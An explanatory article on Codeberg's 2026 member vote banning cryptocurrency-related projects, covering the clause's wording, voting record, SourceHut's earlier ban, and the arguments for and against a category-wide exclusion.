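# Codeberg's 2026 ban on cryptocurrency projects

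## What Codeberg is and what its members decided

Codeberg is a website where programmers store source code and work on it together. Programmers call such a site a forge. It also has tools for reporting bugs, discussing changes and testing them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best-known forge. Codeberg belongs to Codeberg e.V., a registered non-profit association in Berlin whose members set its rules. In July 2026 the members voted to prohibit cryptocurrency projects in the site's terms of use. They also passed a separate motion from the same annual assembly that prohibited projects made mostly of AI-generated code.

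The AI decision is much better documented than the cryptocurrency decision because Codeberg explained it at length on its blog. The record of the cryptocurrency decision consists of one new line in the terms, a discussion thread that the association's officers eventually locked, and an image showing the result.

### The association and the site

Codeberg e.V. has run the site since 2019. It spent about 300 euros that year, as Codeberg noted when it published its 2026 budget. The association is funded by membership fees and donations and has no large sponsor or investor. According to Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of the services run on the association's own machines in a rented facility in Berlin. Accounts are free, and nobody can buy an exemption from the rules. The site runs on Forgejo, which is free software. Its licence lets anyone use, study, share and change it, so anyone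 can set up another forge with it.

Codeberg restricted what users could host well before 2026. Its stated mission is to advance free software and free content, so it expects users to put a free licence on what they publish there. It limits private storage (as a rule of thumb, to 100 megabytes for people who contribute to free software) and directs companies that want private hosting elsewhere.

Codeberg has grown quickly. Its *Monthly Report December 2021* listed 17,634 users and 20,219 repositories, each of which holds one project's files and their history. By late 2025 Codeberg counted more than 300,000 repositories and 200,000 registered accounts, roughly fifteen and eleven times as many. It ran on three servers, with two part-time employees and volunteers.

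The association's membership has also grown, from 556 people and organisations in 2024, by Codeberg's count, to 1,208 in late 2025 and 1,691 paying members in the 2026 budget post. Having an account on the site does not make someone a member. Of the 1,208 members in late 2025, 786 had active voting rights, 415 were supporting members, who pay but cannot vote, and seven were honorary. Companies can join only as supporting members.

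The voting members meet once a year in an assembly. Every two years they elect up to eight people to a presidium, which carries out the proposals the assembly accepts and handles questions about Codeberg's direction. The presidium appoints an executive board of at most three people, which runs daily operations and is liable for them. The members therefore made the cryptocurrency decision themselves, but a few officers and the volunteers who moderate the site have to apply it.

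### Cryptocurrency, as far as the dispute needs it

A cryptocurrency is digital money. A network of computers, rather than a bank, records who owns it. Most cryptocurrencies keep that record in a blockchain, a shared list of transactions. The computers add new entries to the list, and old ones are hard to remove. In Bitcoin and some others, computers compete to add the next entries by performing enormous numbers of otherwise useless calculations. This process, called "proof of work" or mining, is why critics say cryptocurrencies waste electricity.

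A wallet is a program that keeps the secret keys an owner uses to authorise payments. The money exists only as entries in the shared record. A token is a unit of value that somebody issues, often on an existing blockchain. Issuing one is cheap, and a familiar fraud is to promote a new token, sell it to the public and disappear with the proceeds.

A forge holds source code rather than any of this money. The code might be for a wallet, the programs that keep a blockchain running, a new token, or something less directly related. Wallets also share their routines for scrambling data and signing messages with software that has nothing to do with money. A rule about "cryptocurrency related" projects therefore clearly covers some projects, but where it stops is very unclear.

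### The clause

Codeberg changes its terms of use by pull request, a proposed edit that its author publishes for comment before anyone accepts it. Pull request 1254 had the title "Disallow cryptocurrency projects". Its discussion thread, which survives in traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*, includes the new text as commenters quoted it:

> Content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects

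The clause does not define "cryptocurrency related" or list any exceptions. One commenter asked in the thread whether a definition existed anywhere, and nobody supplied one. The main dispute over the clause's meaning was whether it excludes every cryptocurrency project or only those that do harm.

Before the result was out, one commenter warned that a rule that gives an example should make clear that the list is open, and proposed adding "but not limited to". The pull request's author replied that the text had to stay as it was because members had already received it to vote on, but that the presidium or the board could make small clarifications afterwards. The author also thought the spirit of the vote already made the list open. On this reading, cryptocurrency is one example of content that harms Codeberg's reputation, and officers may treat other content the same way. The reply also suggests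 that the officers regard themselves as free to adjust the wording without a new ballot, so the live terms may come to differ in detail from the text above, which is what members voted on. Codeberg has not announced any rewording on its blog.

A commenter with the username defnull wrote that the clause is part of the rule against content "expressing hate or encouraging violence towards a person or group". *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, a discussion on the forum of the privacy project Privacy Guides, contains the same claim, but the passage is copied word for word from defnull's comment, so it isn't independent evidence. The presidium's response is better evidence. When it locked the thread, it referred readers to defnull's comment for the interpretation of the amendment and corrected nothing in it. So defnull is probably right about the placement. The placement is strange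 and explains little about the clause, because a wallet program neither expresses hate nor encourages violence, and the clause has its own test, which is harm to Codeberg's reputation.

That test was not wholly new. In March 2026 a reviewer for ToS;DR, a project that annotates websites' terms of service, quoted a sentence from Codeberg's terms at the time. According to *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), Codeberg could suspend any account whose owner used it to harm the association or its services, even indirectly and in ways the terms did not list. The title is much more alarming than the sentence it describes. Codeberg could thus already act against a user whose project harmed it. The amendment added reputation to the list of grounds and, for the first time, named a kind of software there.

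The wording probably derives from that of SourceHut, a smaller forge that banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022. Its founder, DeVault (2022), gave as one reason that their presence was "harmful to the reputation of SourceHut and its community". Two commenters in the Codeberg thread took SourceHut's ban to be the basis for the new one. DeVault explicitly extended the ban to projects that market themselves with blockchain technology, promised to use discretion, and invited people with a harmless use to ask for permission or appeal a removal. Codeberg's single line has none of those provisions, so its officers were left to supply the missing parts in comments.

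### Dates and votes

In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, the developer マリウス dates the AI-code proposal (pull request 1253) to 29 June 2026 and the cryptocurrency proposal to 2 July, and describes both as business of the 2026 assembly. Codeberg's members discuss proposals at a live meeting and vote online afterwards. Voting on the AI motions lasted 14 days and closed on 22 July, so it must have opened around 8 July.

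The fullest official account, Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, appeared the next day, 23 July. (FLOSS is another name for free software, and LLMs, large language models, are the AI systems that generate code.) It reports two votes. In the first, the association committed itself not to train AI systems on its users' code or data. In the second, members changed the terms to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning those whose developers left most of the writing to an AI system. The post then gives the reasons, mostly cost, collaboration and trust, followed by informal guidelines, with examples, on which AI-assisted projects are still acceptable. It does not mention cryptocurrency, and Codeberg's blog has no companion post on the subject, so owners of wallet projects had to look for guidance in a comment thread.

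The AI-code motion passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, so 69 per cent of the 516 ballots were in favour. Codeberg put turnout at around half of its active members, which implies an electorate of a little over 1,000. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a news site for users of the Ubuntu operating system, gave the same figures and closing date, and also wrote only about AI.

The cryptocurrency motion won a majority, but there are no comparable figures for its size. The person who opened the pull request wrote "This has passed" in the thread and attached the result as an image. Neither Codeberg's blog nor the news reports gave the numbers in text. Codeberg also gave no separate closing date for this ballot. The proposals were close together, so it presumably ran alongside the AI votes.

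After somebody posted the thread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, it filled with comments from people who had never contributed to the repository. Most objected, and a few applauded. The presidium locked the discussion, citing "apparent brigading by users from external sites", meaning that outsiders had organised to flood it. In the same note, it stressed that the membership as a whole had made the decision, and that any member who disliked it could propose a reversal at the next assembly. Many ordinary users first heard of the change some other way. マリウス learned of it from a banner at the top of the site, after the matter had been settled.

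At least one project of some size left in response. On 22 August, Sudhanshu K (2026) reported in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* that the web browser Helium had removed its mirrors from Codeberg. Mirrors are copies of repositories whose main versions are hosted elsewhere.

### Errors in the reporting

Most readers outside Codeberg learned of the story through Hackaday, a technology site, on 24 July. In *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*, Posch (2026) wrote that the AI ban "follows on the heels of a similar ban on cryptocurrency-related projects". This may be defensible as a description of the order of the announcements, but it misleadingly suggests that Codeberg banned cryptocurrency first and then moved on to AI. The AI-code proposal came three days before the cryptocurrency proposal, and both went to the members from the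 same assembly as separate motions. The order of the announcements is therefore not enough to show that the cryptocurrency ban set a precedent for the AI ban.

The tally has caused more confusion. Posch correctly reported 358 to 144 as the result on AI-generated code, but the article's headline covered both bans and the text gave no other figures. A hurried reader could conclude that 358 people voted against cryptocurrency. The actual number may be the same, lower or higher. It can't be inferred from the AI-code result because support varied between motions. Codeberg described the AI-code vote as the more controversial of the two on AI.

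Posch also described the other AI motion as forbidding the scraping, or automated bulk copying, of project code for use in AI systems. The members adopted something narrower, a statement about what Codeberg will do with the code it hosts. It does not bind the outside companies whose crawlers, according to Codeberg, regularly put its servers under heavy load.

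## The case for excluding cryptocurrency projects

The members who voted for the cryptocurrency clause did so anonymously and gave no reasons, which the rules did not require. When someone in the discussion thread asked whether voters had to justify their choice, another commenter replied "No" and linked to the association's election regulations, as traeai's copy of the thread shows. Readers can therefore only infer the majority's reasons from the sources behind the proposal and from what supporters wrote in public. Those supporters may not have voted, and one of the most enthusiastic was not yet a member.

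### What the proposal cited

The surviving copy of the thread lacks the proposal's opening text, but its references can be guessed from a critic's reply. The critic asked how cryptocurrency projects harm Codeberg's reputation, then listed four items apparently taken from the proposal.

One was a thread on Codeberg's forum. Its address contained the words "taking a stance against cryptocurrency", so the idea probably had some history at Codeberg before 2026. The critic followed the link and got an error message, and the thread's contents are lost. Two more were entries 794 and 2184 in the tracker where Codeberg's users raise questions about the site. Nobody in the discussion described them, so their arguments are missing too. The last was a sentence linking "these domains" to fraud and high-risk investments. It matches, word for word, the start of the reasons the rival forge SourceHut gave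 for its own ban in 2022.

SourceHut's announcement is the only one of the four whose reasoning survives in the record of the dispute. It is also the fullest case for excluding cryptocurrency projects that any forge has offered Codeberg's members, so it is the best place to look for the strongest version of the argument.

### SourceHut's reasons

On 31 October 2022, SourceHut's founder published *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed* (DeVault, 2022). His first argument was that cryptocurrency and blockchain have strong links to scams and risky investments that take advantage of people in economic hardship. A scheme that sells hope of quick riches to people with few other hopes is harder to dismiss than a wealthy speculator's lost bet, which is nobody else's problem.

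DeVault then argued that people had found few or no legitimate uses for the technology and mostly used it for get-rich-quick schemes and crime. His examples of crime were ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), illicit trade and the evasion of sanctions. The case for a ban depends heavily on this claim about usefulness. Email also carries a great deal of fraud, but nobody wants forges to ban mail software, because email's ordinary uses are so obviously valuable. If cryptocurrency had ordinary uses of similar value, fraud would be a reason to remove only the fraudsters.

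DeVault also argued that cryptocurrency projects "often" encourage large-scale waste of energy and electronics. The word "often" is accurate, since the complaint applies to currencies that rely on mining and hardly at all to the rest.

The reasons so far are arguments against cryptocurrency in general, and a forge could accept them all and still do nothing. DeVault's last two reasons concern the host. He wrote that cryptocurrency projects on SourceHut expose new victims to the scams and harm the reputation of the site and its community. Even an unrelated project's reputation suffers a little if visitors come to associate its forge with scams. DeVault offered no figures for any of this, and no example of a person who had lost money through a page on SourceHut.

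### The longer argument behind the ban

Whitney (2022) remarked in the news report *SourceHut to remove all cryptocurrency-related projects* that SourceHut's ban should not have surprised regular readers of DeVault's blog. Eighteen months earlier, DeVault (2021) had made a much angrier and more detailed case in *Cryptocurrency is an abject disaster*, two parts of which go beyond the announcement.

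The first part is about the direct harm cryptocurrency had done to SourceHut. Many forges offer continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests a project after each change, which means letting strangers run programs on the forge's computers. DeVault argued that before cryptocurrency, strangers could do little harm with this access. They might send spam, but the forge could block the network port that mail uses. Mining gave them a way to turn stolen processor time straight into money. Hosts across the industry formed working groups to fight the miners and lost thousands of hours of engineering time. From May 2021 SourceHut let only paying users run builds, a change that affected about half of the service's users. Four years later, in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) described alternating between periods of building defences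 and near-complete outages, when miners got round the defences and took up all the available computing power.

Of the harms that supporters cite, mining abuse has the best first-hand evidence, but it is a weaker argument for Codeberg's clause than it looks. The miners who abused SourceHut's machines did not need to publish a wallet or a token there, so a ban on cryptocurrency code would not have stopped them. SourceHut treats mining and cryptocurrency content separately, prohibiting them in different lists in its terms. DeVault did not mention mining abuse among the reasons for the 2022 content ban.

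The other part of the argument concerns trust, and it better supports a ban on the whole category. Developers of ordinary free software want people to use a program because it is good, but developers who hold a token get rich if enough people adopt it, so they have a reason to promote the software whether it is good or not. DeVault had come to dread reading about promising new technology because the page so often ended with a coin for sale. To developers who insist that their own project is honest, he replied that a hundred others make the same promise while planning to move money from users to founders, and that investors will favour whichever is more profitable. He said that someone who is "the only honest person in the room" should consider finding another room. Outsiders cannot rely on assurances of honesty, since a swindler would give the same ones.

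DeVault disclosed that he had owned less than $10,000 of Bitcoin before 2016, made a modest profit and had none by 2021. He asked anyone commenting on the essay to disclose their holdings too because, he argued, people who own a cryptocurrency need others to believe in it.

Some of the essay's arguments are outdated. DeVault conceded that people in a few collapsed economies do use cryptocurrency as money, but argued that miners drain electricity from poor rural communities and that cryptocurrency therefore exploits failed states. That argument doesn't apply to currencies without mining. He also claimed that rich holders would always block attempts to replace mining with something less wasteful. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining in September 2022, several weeks before SourceHut announced its ban.

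### How SourceHut designed and applied its rule

SourceHut's ban was milder than DeVault's rhetoric. It allowed appeals and requests for permission. DeVault accepted that the basic idea of a blockchain might be useful, and the ban included blockchain projects only "for the time being". Projects that merely accepted donations in cryptocurrency could stay, though he strongly discouraged the practice. Other affected projects had until 1 January 2023, about two months, to move. SourceHut offered a tool for exporting account data, and the announcement listed Codeberg among the services that could import it. A project that moved to Codeberg in 2022 may have faced another ban in 2026.

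In February 2026, SourceHut's online terms still prohibited "content related to cryptocurrency or blockchain technologies", alongside malware and explicit sexual material. The list had no exception for harmless projects. SourceHut's promise of discretion is in its announcement, which is not part of the terms. Codeberg's officers later softened their own clause in a similar way, in a comment thread, without changing its text.

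It is unknown how often SourceHut has used its discretion. The titles of its blog posts up to May 2026 include no report on removals, permissions or appeals. One customer recalled asking DeVault about the rule when it came out, because tamper-evident records can look a lot like a blockchain, and being told that it depended on what the customer had in mind. When it announced a ban on AI-assisted work in August 2026, SourceHut (2026) said that, as with its other policy changes, it would judge possible violations case by case and was open to exceptions. It added that it treats most breaches of its terms with "patience and understanding". These are statements of intent, but they are consistent with each other and suggest that a forge can write a strict rule and enforce it gently. The company also refuses cryptocurrency as payment for its own services, but this is only slight evidence of principle,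 since DeVault (2025), in *SourceHut is now accepting payments in Euro*, listed PayPal in the same sentence as another method that SourceHut had considered and turned down.

The rule has lasted more than three and a half years without forcing SourceHut to close or back down. SourceHut has published nothing that shows whether the rule saved anyone from a scam.

The August 2026 announcement also helps with the worry that moral rules for code hosting have no natural stopping point. SourceHut said that it holds many political views that it does not turn into policy. For example, it said that a hosting rule about Palestine would stir up controversy, add to the staff's workload and contribute nothing useful, and that the staff lack the knowledge to write a wise one. It said AI was different because it overlaps with software development and open source, where the staff are experts. SourceHut did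 not apply this test of expertise to cryptocurrency, where it gives a mixed result. People who run a forge know a lot about mining abuse and about what happens to software when its authors are selling a coin. They know much less about sanctions or the finances of poor households, and DeVault's 2022 reasons rely heavily on those.

### What Codeberg's supporters added

Few people defended the clause at length in the thread, and those who did wrote mostly about values. One praised Codeberg for being willing to take an ethical stance and contrasted it with the "technolibertarian dystopia" of other sites. Another, the enthusiast who was not yet a member, argued that cryptocurrency and AI-generated code do society more harm than good, that Codeberg should favour projects that benefit humanity "without pretending that technology is neutral", and that plenty of other sites will host the rest. The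 same person wanted more transparency about moderation, but trusted the association to keep the site sane.

With the phrase about neutrality, the commenter was answering the familiar defence that code is only a tool and that any blame belongs to whoever misuses it. The commenter did not explain the answer, but one version of it follows from DeVault's point about incentives. A token's early holders profit when later buyers arrive, so the design gives its makers a motive to recruit buyers. If that is right, a host that publishes the code is helping to recruit them, whatever it thinks of the result. This argument is much more convincing for a new token than for a wallet, whose author may have nothing to sell.

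A similar exchange followed when Slashdot, a technology discussion site, reposted Posch's report. An anonymous reader compared the cryptocurrency ban to smashing a thermometer because one dislikes the temperature, and said that a competent society regulates abuse instead of demanding that a technology disappear. Someone replied by asking why a technology should deserve protection "just by virtue of existing". The question is fair, since the burden of proof looks different if hosting is a gift. Another reader argued more practically that Codeberg is a donation-funded service with some rules, that hosting is fairly cheap, and that anyone who dislikes the rules can start a rival, at home if need be. One reader who had been hesitating to leave GitHub said the news was reassuring enough to start moving projects to Codeberg. The two bans may therefore have improved Codeberg's reputation with some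 people, although that reader did not say which one mattered.

People have also argued outside the forges that donated computing should serve a public purpose. *Compile Farm acceptable usage* is a mailing-list discussion from around the end of 2024 among users of a shared pool of machines for developing free software. One participant argued that the farm exists for work that benefits user freedom, and that cryptocurrency hardly qualifies even if its code is technically open source. Jonathan Wakely said he would strongly support a ban because he considered any proof-of-work system environmentally disastrous and ethically unjustifiable, even under a free licence. An opponent, who in effect accepted that the farm should serve user freedom, answered that Bitcoin greatly benefits that freedom and is good for the environment.

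### The argument in premises

Nobody has set out the supporters' case as a single argument. Put together from these sources, it looks like this:

1. People use cryptocurrency mostly for fraud, speculation and crime, and many of those who lose money can't afford to.
2. Its legitimate uses are too few to make up for that harm.
3. Many cryptocurrencies also waste electricity and hardware.
4. A forge that hosts cryptocurrency projects helps scams reach new victims and damages its own reputation.
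5. Moderators cannot reliably separate honest cryptocurrency projects from dishonest ones at a cost the forge can bear.
6. A forge that depends on donations and volunteers should keep its resources for software that benefits the public, even if the law would allow it to host more.
7. Excluded projects can find another host without much trouble, so exclusion costs their authors little.

Conclusion: Codeberg should exclude cryptocurrency projects as a category.

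No supporter stated premise 5 in quite this form. It is a charitable reading of DeVault's remark about the only honest person in the room. The argument depends on it because, if moderators can easily tell a scam from an honest wallet, the harm done by scams is only a reason to remove scams, which Codeberg could already do.

SourceHut's permission procedure is compatible with this premise if its purpose is to shift work from staff to applicants. Staff who can judge an application can presumably also judge a project, but under a general ban with exceptions, applicants have to show that their projects are harmless, and staff do not have to investigate every new repository. This is probably the most defensible form of the supporters' position, but the clause Codeberg's members voted for has no procedure for exceptions.

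A more modest argument does not depend on fraud or crime. Someone who considers cryptocurrency merely useless could argue that Codeberg's server capacity is scarce, that donors did not give money to host such projects, and that other hosts will accept them. This argument is harder to refute because it claims less. But it would apply equally to thousands of abandoned games and half-finished text editors, which nobody has proposed to remove, and the clause that members adopted concerns harm to Codeberg's reputation, not usefulness.

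## The case against excluding cryptocurrency projects

Some opponents of the clause are Bitcoin enthusiasts, but others dislike cryptocurrency and still think the ban is a mistake. Supporters will find this second group harder to answer because its members already accept much of DeVault's complaint. One participant in the Privacy Guides discussion, *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, described themselves as "notoriously not a cryptocurrency fan" and called the ban "clearly a bad move".

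Critics argue that a ban punishes harmless projects for what swindlers do, takes tools away from people who need them, and makes later bans easier. They often make these three arguments together, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the others. For example, a wallet author may find the ban unfair without expecting Codeberg to ban anything else.

### Harmless projects and the scams around them

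In the pull request thread that traeai preserves, one developer wrote "I also despise the amount of fraud coming from the crypto space", but thought it extreme to ban a whole category of software because of its bad actors and felt nervous about continuing to recommend Codeberg. Another found a ban on scams of any kind entirely reasonable and objected only to banning everything related. A third commenter asked about someone studying blockchains who wants to write a cryptocurrency to learn how they work.

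Several critics weaken their case by treating fraud as exceptional. One wrote of "isolated cases", another of "a few scams". The blogger マリウス more candidly concedes that cryptocurrency might have produced more outright scams than almost any other area of software. The fairness argument still holds, because it requires only that some cryptocurrency projects are harmless and that Codeberg can already remove the others one at a time. If the clause covers every cryptocurrency project, the only new power it gives Codeberg is to remove projects that are not scams.

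The supporters' best reply is that moderators can't easily tell projects that try to harvest people's money from those that try to secure it. One commenter proposed a test, reasoning that software with no token and no means of speculation must be trying to secure money. This partly answers DeVault's point about incentives, since a developer with nothing to sell has little reason to recruit buyers. Moderators could also apply the test quickly, but it would misclassify some projects in both directions. A fake wallet can steal its users' keys without issuing a token, and a project can issue a currency without inviting anyone to speculate.

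The author of DirectDemocracy claimed to have built a project of that last kind. It is an electronic voting app on Codeberg, and the version under development has its own currency, the drachma. The author offered the thread a detailed defence:

- The drachma needs no mining. The network agrees on new entries through a lottery that takes very little computing power.
- It loses value over time by design, so nobody gains by hoarding it.
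- Each participating citizen receives a daily basic income, which the system adjusts for the drachma's inflation. The author modelled it on payments in ancient Athens that let poorer citizens take part in public life.

The author had chosen Codeberg for its ethical and political stance, and would not move to GitHub because the project was supposed to be independent of billionaires. Nobody in the thread examined whether the design would work, but if the description is accurate, most of DeVault's reasons do not apply to the project. It doesn't waste electricity on mining, and a currency built to lose value is poorly suited to a get-rich-quick scheme. A moderator who read the comment would have little reason to call the project a scam, but a ban on the whole category would still exclude it.

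Codeberg's officers have pointed to a narrower interpretation, under which only harmful projects must leave. If they apply it consistently, DirectDemocracy can stay and the fairness objection is much weaker. Some harmless projects may still stay away because outsiders have heard that Codeberg bans all cryptocurrency projects. In *Haskell on Codeberg*, a forum thread inviting Haskell programmers to move their projects there, the organiser warned that Codeberg "has a policy against LLMs and crypto projects" and so did not suit everyone. The organiser was promoting Codeberg and expressed no view on the policy, so hostility doesn't explain the broad description.

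### People who depend on the tools

DeVault's reasons for SourceHut's ban included illicit trade and sanctions evasion. One commenter in traeai's copy of the thread replied that ordinary people in sanctioned countries, including LGBTQ+ people, depend on those same uses of cryptocurrency. The commenter said they use it to buy goods and exchange money with people abroad when their governments might prosecute them for it under laws on "extremism" or foreign agents.

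The commenter gave the example of an anti-war transgender person stuck in Russia who buys hormone medication from a lab, using a wallet for Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who paid whom. A friend uses Tether, a token meant to keep the value of a US dollar, to rent a foreign server that gets around internet censorship. The commenter addresses this person sarcastically, as if Codeberg were explaining why they must do without. The commenter doesn't make clear whether the person is real and names none of the tools, so the example is a plausible use rather than a documented case.

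The argument is still a serious objection to DeVault's treatment of illicit trade and sanctions evasion as evidence that cryptocurrency has few legitimate uses. Buying medicine that a government forbids is illicit trade, yet many supporters of Codeberg's ban would presumably think it justified. Some of what DeVault counted as harm may therefore be a benefit, though the commenter offered no evidence of how much.

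Another commenter was working on a project to bring "privacy, security, and autonomy" to groups at risk, and said the motion's wording meant Codeberg could no longer host it. The commenter angrily asked what to call people who "weaponize their hate" against developers, but didn't explain what the project had to do with cryptocurrency, so it is unclear whether the clause covers it.

Removing a repository would harm users later and indirectly, because it does not disable wallets already installed or freeze any money. The commenter who wrote about Russia expected the tools to move either to a corporate host, which would probably impose its own restrictions, or to separate servers that are harder to maintain and reach. Users would have to wait while the tools moved.

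Shortly before Codeberg's vote, Bitcoin developers had trouble with GitHub, a corporate host. In June, TheBlueMatt (2026) reported in *Migrating Off GitHub* that GitHub had barred the Lightning Development Kit, software for fast Bitcoin payments, from its automated building and testing service during a release. GitHub cited violations of its terms but would not say what they were, even after an appeal through a large corporate account. TheBlueMatt planned to move to a Forgejo server shared with another Bitcoin project, and a month later described the result as mostly good. Another developer had warned that a public server would in practice require a paid administrator. A group of established projects can cover that cost more easily than the lone author of a privacy tool.

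The argument is therefore weak against a ban by one forge, but it would be much stronger if many forges adopted the same ban. Supporters of the ban say that excluded projects can go elsewhere, which is true as long as other forges don't follow Codeberg's example.

### Whether one ban leads to another

マリウス owns no project in either banned category and had moved to Codeberg only a few months earlier, partly because of stories that GitHub had arbitrarily banned legitimate developers. マリウス objects that a home for free software now tells its users which kinds of software are good. マリウス argues in the essay that once a platform can remove a category for harming its reputation, what matters is whether code fits a position the platform has taken, rather than whether it is legal or useful.

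The essay describes how such bans spread. When a real problem appears, an unpopular category gets the blame, and the platform bans that category instead of dealing with the problem. That ban then serves as a precedent for the next one, and people who supported the first are rarely asked about the second. マリウス adds that every platform that comes to mind became divisive once it started enforcing an ideology, but names none of them, so readers can't check the claim.

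Codeberg's wording makes the essay's worry more concrete. If the clause's list is open, as the pull request's author thought, officers could exclude another unpopular kind of software without asking the members to vote again, though nothing suggests that they want to.

Codeberg's two bans can't be used to test the prediction, because the AI proposal came first. One worried commenter asked whether AI projects would be next, apparently unaware that members had already considered them.

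SourceHut looks like a better test of whether one ban makes the next easier. It banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022 and AI-assisted work nearly four years later. Its AI ban goes further than Codeberg's, since it also excludes software with generative AI features. When SourceHut announced that ban, it first mentioned Codeberg's decision on AI and said it had been considering a similar step for some time. It did not cite its own cryptocurrency ban as a reason. It called its rationale "more about politics and ethics than anything else", and its complaints about wasted energy and the exploitation of poor people resemble the ones DeVault made in 2022. The same values could have led to both bans without the first making the second easier.

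The record suggests that forges influence each other's policies. Codeberg probably borrowed its cryptocurrency clause from SourceHut, which later discussed its own AI policy with Codeberg's in mind. If bans spread this way, excluded projects may not always have somewhere else to go, although these two small forges make up only a small part of the market.

Opponents also make an argument about consistency, though it is often presented as one about precedent. The commenter who wrote about Russia asked whether Codeberg would next ban BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, because people mostly use it for piracy and it consumes bandwidth and computing power. YouTube downloaders would follow, and then encrypted messaging, since supposedly "only criminals use Matrix", a messaging network. This is far-fetched as a prediction but much better as a test of consistency. If misuse and waste are enough to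 exclude one kind of tool, supporters of the ban need to explain why they are not enough to exclude the others.

Supporters can answer, as with email, that the legitimate uses are obviously valuable, but this depends on DeVault's disputed claim that cryptocurrency has almost no legitimate uses. The enthusiast who was not yet a member instead mocked "crypto grifters" for suggesting that Codeberg would ban SHA-256 next. SHA-256 is a standard routine for producing a digital fingerprint of data, and a vast amount of ordinary software uses it. The mockery is therefore fair, but it doesn't answer the question about BitTorrent.

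### Labels and quotas instead of a ban

マリウス also proposed keeping both cryptocurrency projects and projects with AI-generated code on the site. Authors would tick a box to declare that a repository was of either kind. Codeberg would put the declared projects on separate infrastructure with fewer resources and set quotas for them, and it might charge their authors for what they used. Each project's page would automatically carry a notice that Codeberg was not responsible for its quality or correctness. The notice could also state that Codeberg disapproved of cryptocurrency. Declaring a project honestly would cost nothing, at least at first, but Codeberg could immediately and permanently ban an author caught hiding the truth.

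Quotas and charges would help protect donated resources, as the supporters want, but nobody has shown that cryptocurrency projects strain those resources. マリウス took the problem of cost from Codeberg's post about AI, in which Codeberg complained that some projects with a single developer and virtually no users consume as much as its largest community projects, or more. Codeberg added that a type of drive it once bought for 700 euros now costs 3,700. It made no such complaint about cryptocurrency code, and a wallet's repository needs no more space than that of any other program of the same size.

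Quotas address hosting costs, but the cryptocurrency clause is about reputation, and a scam would be just as embarrassing if it ran under a quota. The essay's proposed disclaimers are a reasonable answer if the worry is that visitors will mistake hosting for approval. They would not satisfy someone who believes that publishing the code helps the scheme, whatever the host thinks of it. Charging might make matters worse, because Codeberg would then take money from projects it publicly condemned.

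The labelling proposal does less for possible victims. Its notice would be about quality and wouldn't warn of theft, and people who follow a link straight to a download may never see it. A scammer could truthfully tick the cryptocurrency box without breaking any of the new rules, so Codeberg would still have to find and remove scams individually. Supporters of the ban who wanted Codeberg to take an ethical stand would get a label instead of the exclusion they voted for.

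The essay's scheme would help moderators somewhat, since authors would classify their own projects. But it needs a definition of "cryptocurrency related" even more than the ban does. One commenter had written a toolkit for CBOR, a general format for storing data, and wondered whether the toolkit counted because the cryptocurrency Cardano uses CBOR heavily. If moderators judge cases individually, an author who guesses wrong may only need to talk with them, but under the scheme the same mistake could look like a false declaration and lead to a permanent ban.

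The proposal also covers a whole category of projects, as the ban does. An honest wallet would get fewer resources and a warning label because other people run scams, and Codeberg would still have to choose which kinds of software to treat this way, a choice マリウス wanted to spare it. But these penalties are far milder than removal, which makes a large difference for a project like DirectDemocracy.

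A rule about conduct would avoid singling out a category of projects. In *Codeberg Divides*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) argued, about AI-generated code, that if the real objection is to spam and abusive use of resources, Codeberg should write rules against those. The equivalent here would be an explicit rule against fraudulent projects of any kind. It would not affect students or honest wallet authors, and would mostly spell out a power Codeberg already has. It would not address the concerns of members who object to cryptocurrency itself.

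## Does the rule cover every cryptocurrency project or only harmful ones?

Codeberg's members prohibited "content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". On a broad reading, they decided that cryptocurrency projects harm Codeberg's reputation and banned them all. On a narrow reading, they banned only content that harms Codeberg's reputation and mentioned cryptocurrency as an area where such content is common, which would make the clause close to a rule about conduct. An honest wallet would break the rule only on the broad reading.

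### Why most people read it as a ban on the category

The proposal's title, "Disallow cryptocurrency projects", has no qualification. In traeai's copy of the discussion thread, one commenter cited that title and a banner at the top of the site, and concluded that members had banned a category instead of giving an example. The copy doesn't include the commenter's picture of the banner, so its wording is lost. マリウス wrote of a "blanket ban", and Posch did not suggest that any cryptocurrency project might stay. These readings show how the announcement came across, but they are weak evidence of what members meant, because outsiders were all working from the same few words.

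The same commenter argued that Codeberg had followed SourceHut, which banned the whole category. This argument has some merit because DeVault assumed that the mere presence of cryptocurrency projects harmed SourceHut's reputation, and Codeberg's proposer made harm to reputation part of the rule. If the proposer also adopted DeVault's assumption, every cryptocurrency project counts as harming Codeberg's reputation, and moderators don't need to assess each one.

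But SourceHut allowed exceptions, so copying its policy exactly would also have let some harmless projects stay. On SourceHut, a wallet's author has to persuade the staff to allow it, while under the narrow reading of Codeberg's clause, a wallet may stay unless moderators find something wrong with it.

### The argument that cryptocurrency is only an example

The main argument for the narrow reading came from the commenter defnull, who said the rule is about content that harms Codeberg's reputation and that members added cryptocurrency, "the scammy kind", as an example. On this reading, a project that doesn't scam people or do "other shady stuff" is outside the rule, whatever its subject. Defnull thought that reading the clause as a ban on everything remotely related to cryptocurrency required "a complete lack of trust in Codeberg".

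Defnull also tried to calm fears that people could abuse a vague rule to get projects removed. Big platforms often act on complaints without investigating because that is quicker and safer, so their users have to prove their innocence. Defnull argued that at Codeberg, nobody has a right to get a cryptocurrency project removed, and moderators can dismiss a false complaint without disproving it. Banning a project is also more work than leaving it alone. Defnull therefore didn't expect a purge, and thought Codeberg would remove only "the worst and most obvious offenders" after a person had looked at each one.

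That forecast is plausible for a site that relies on volunteer moderators. Codeberg made similar promises about its AI-code clause. It told users not to expect a mass deletion within days and said moderators would not start by compiling a complete list of repositories to remove. But light enforcement wouldn't show which reading of the rule is right. Moderators might leave an honest wallet alone because the rule permits it, or because nobody has had time to remove it, in which case its author can't count on it staying.

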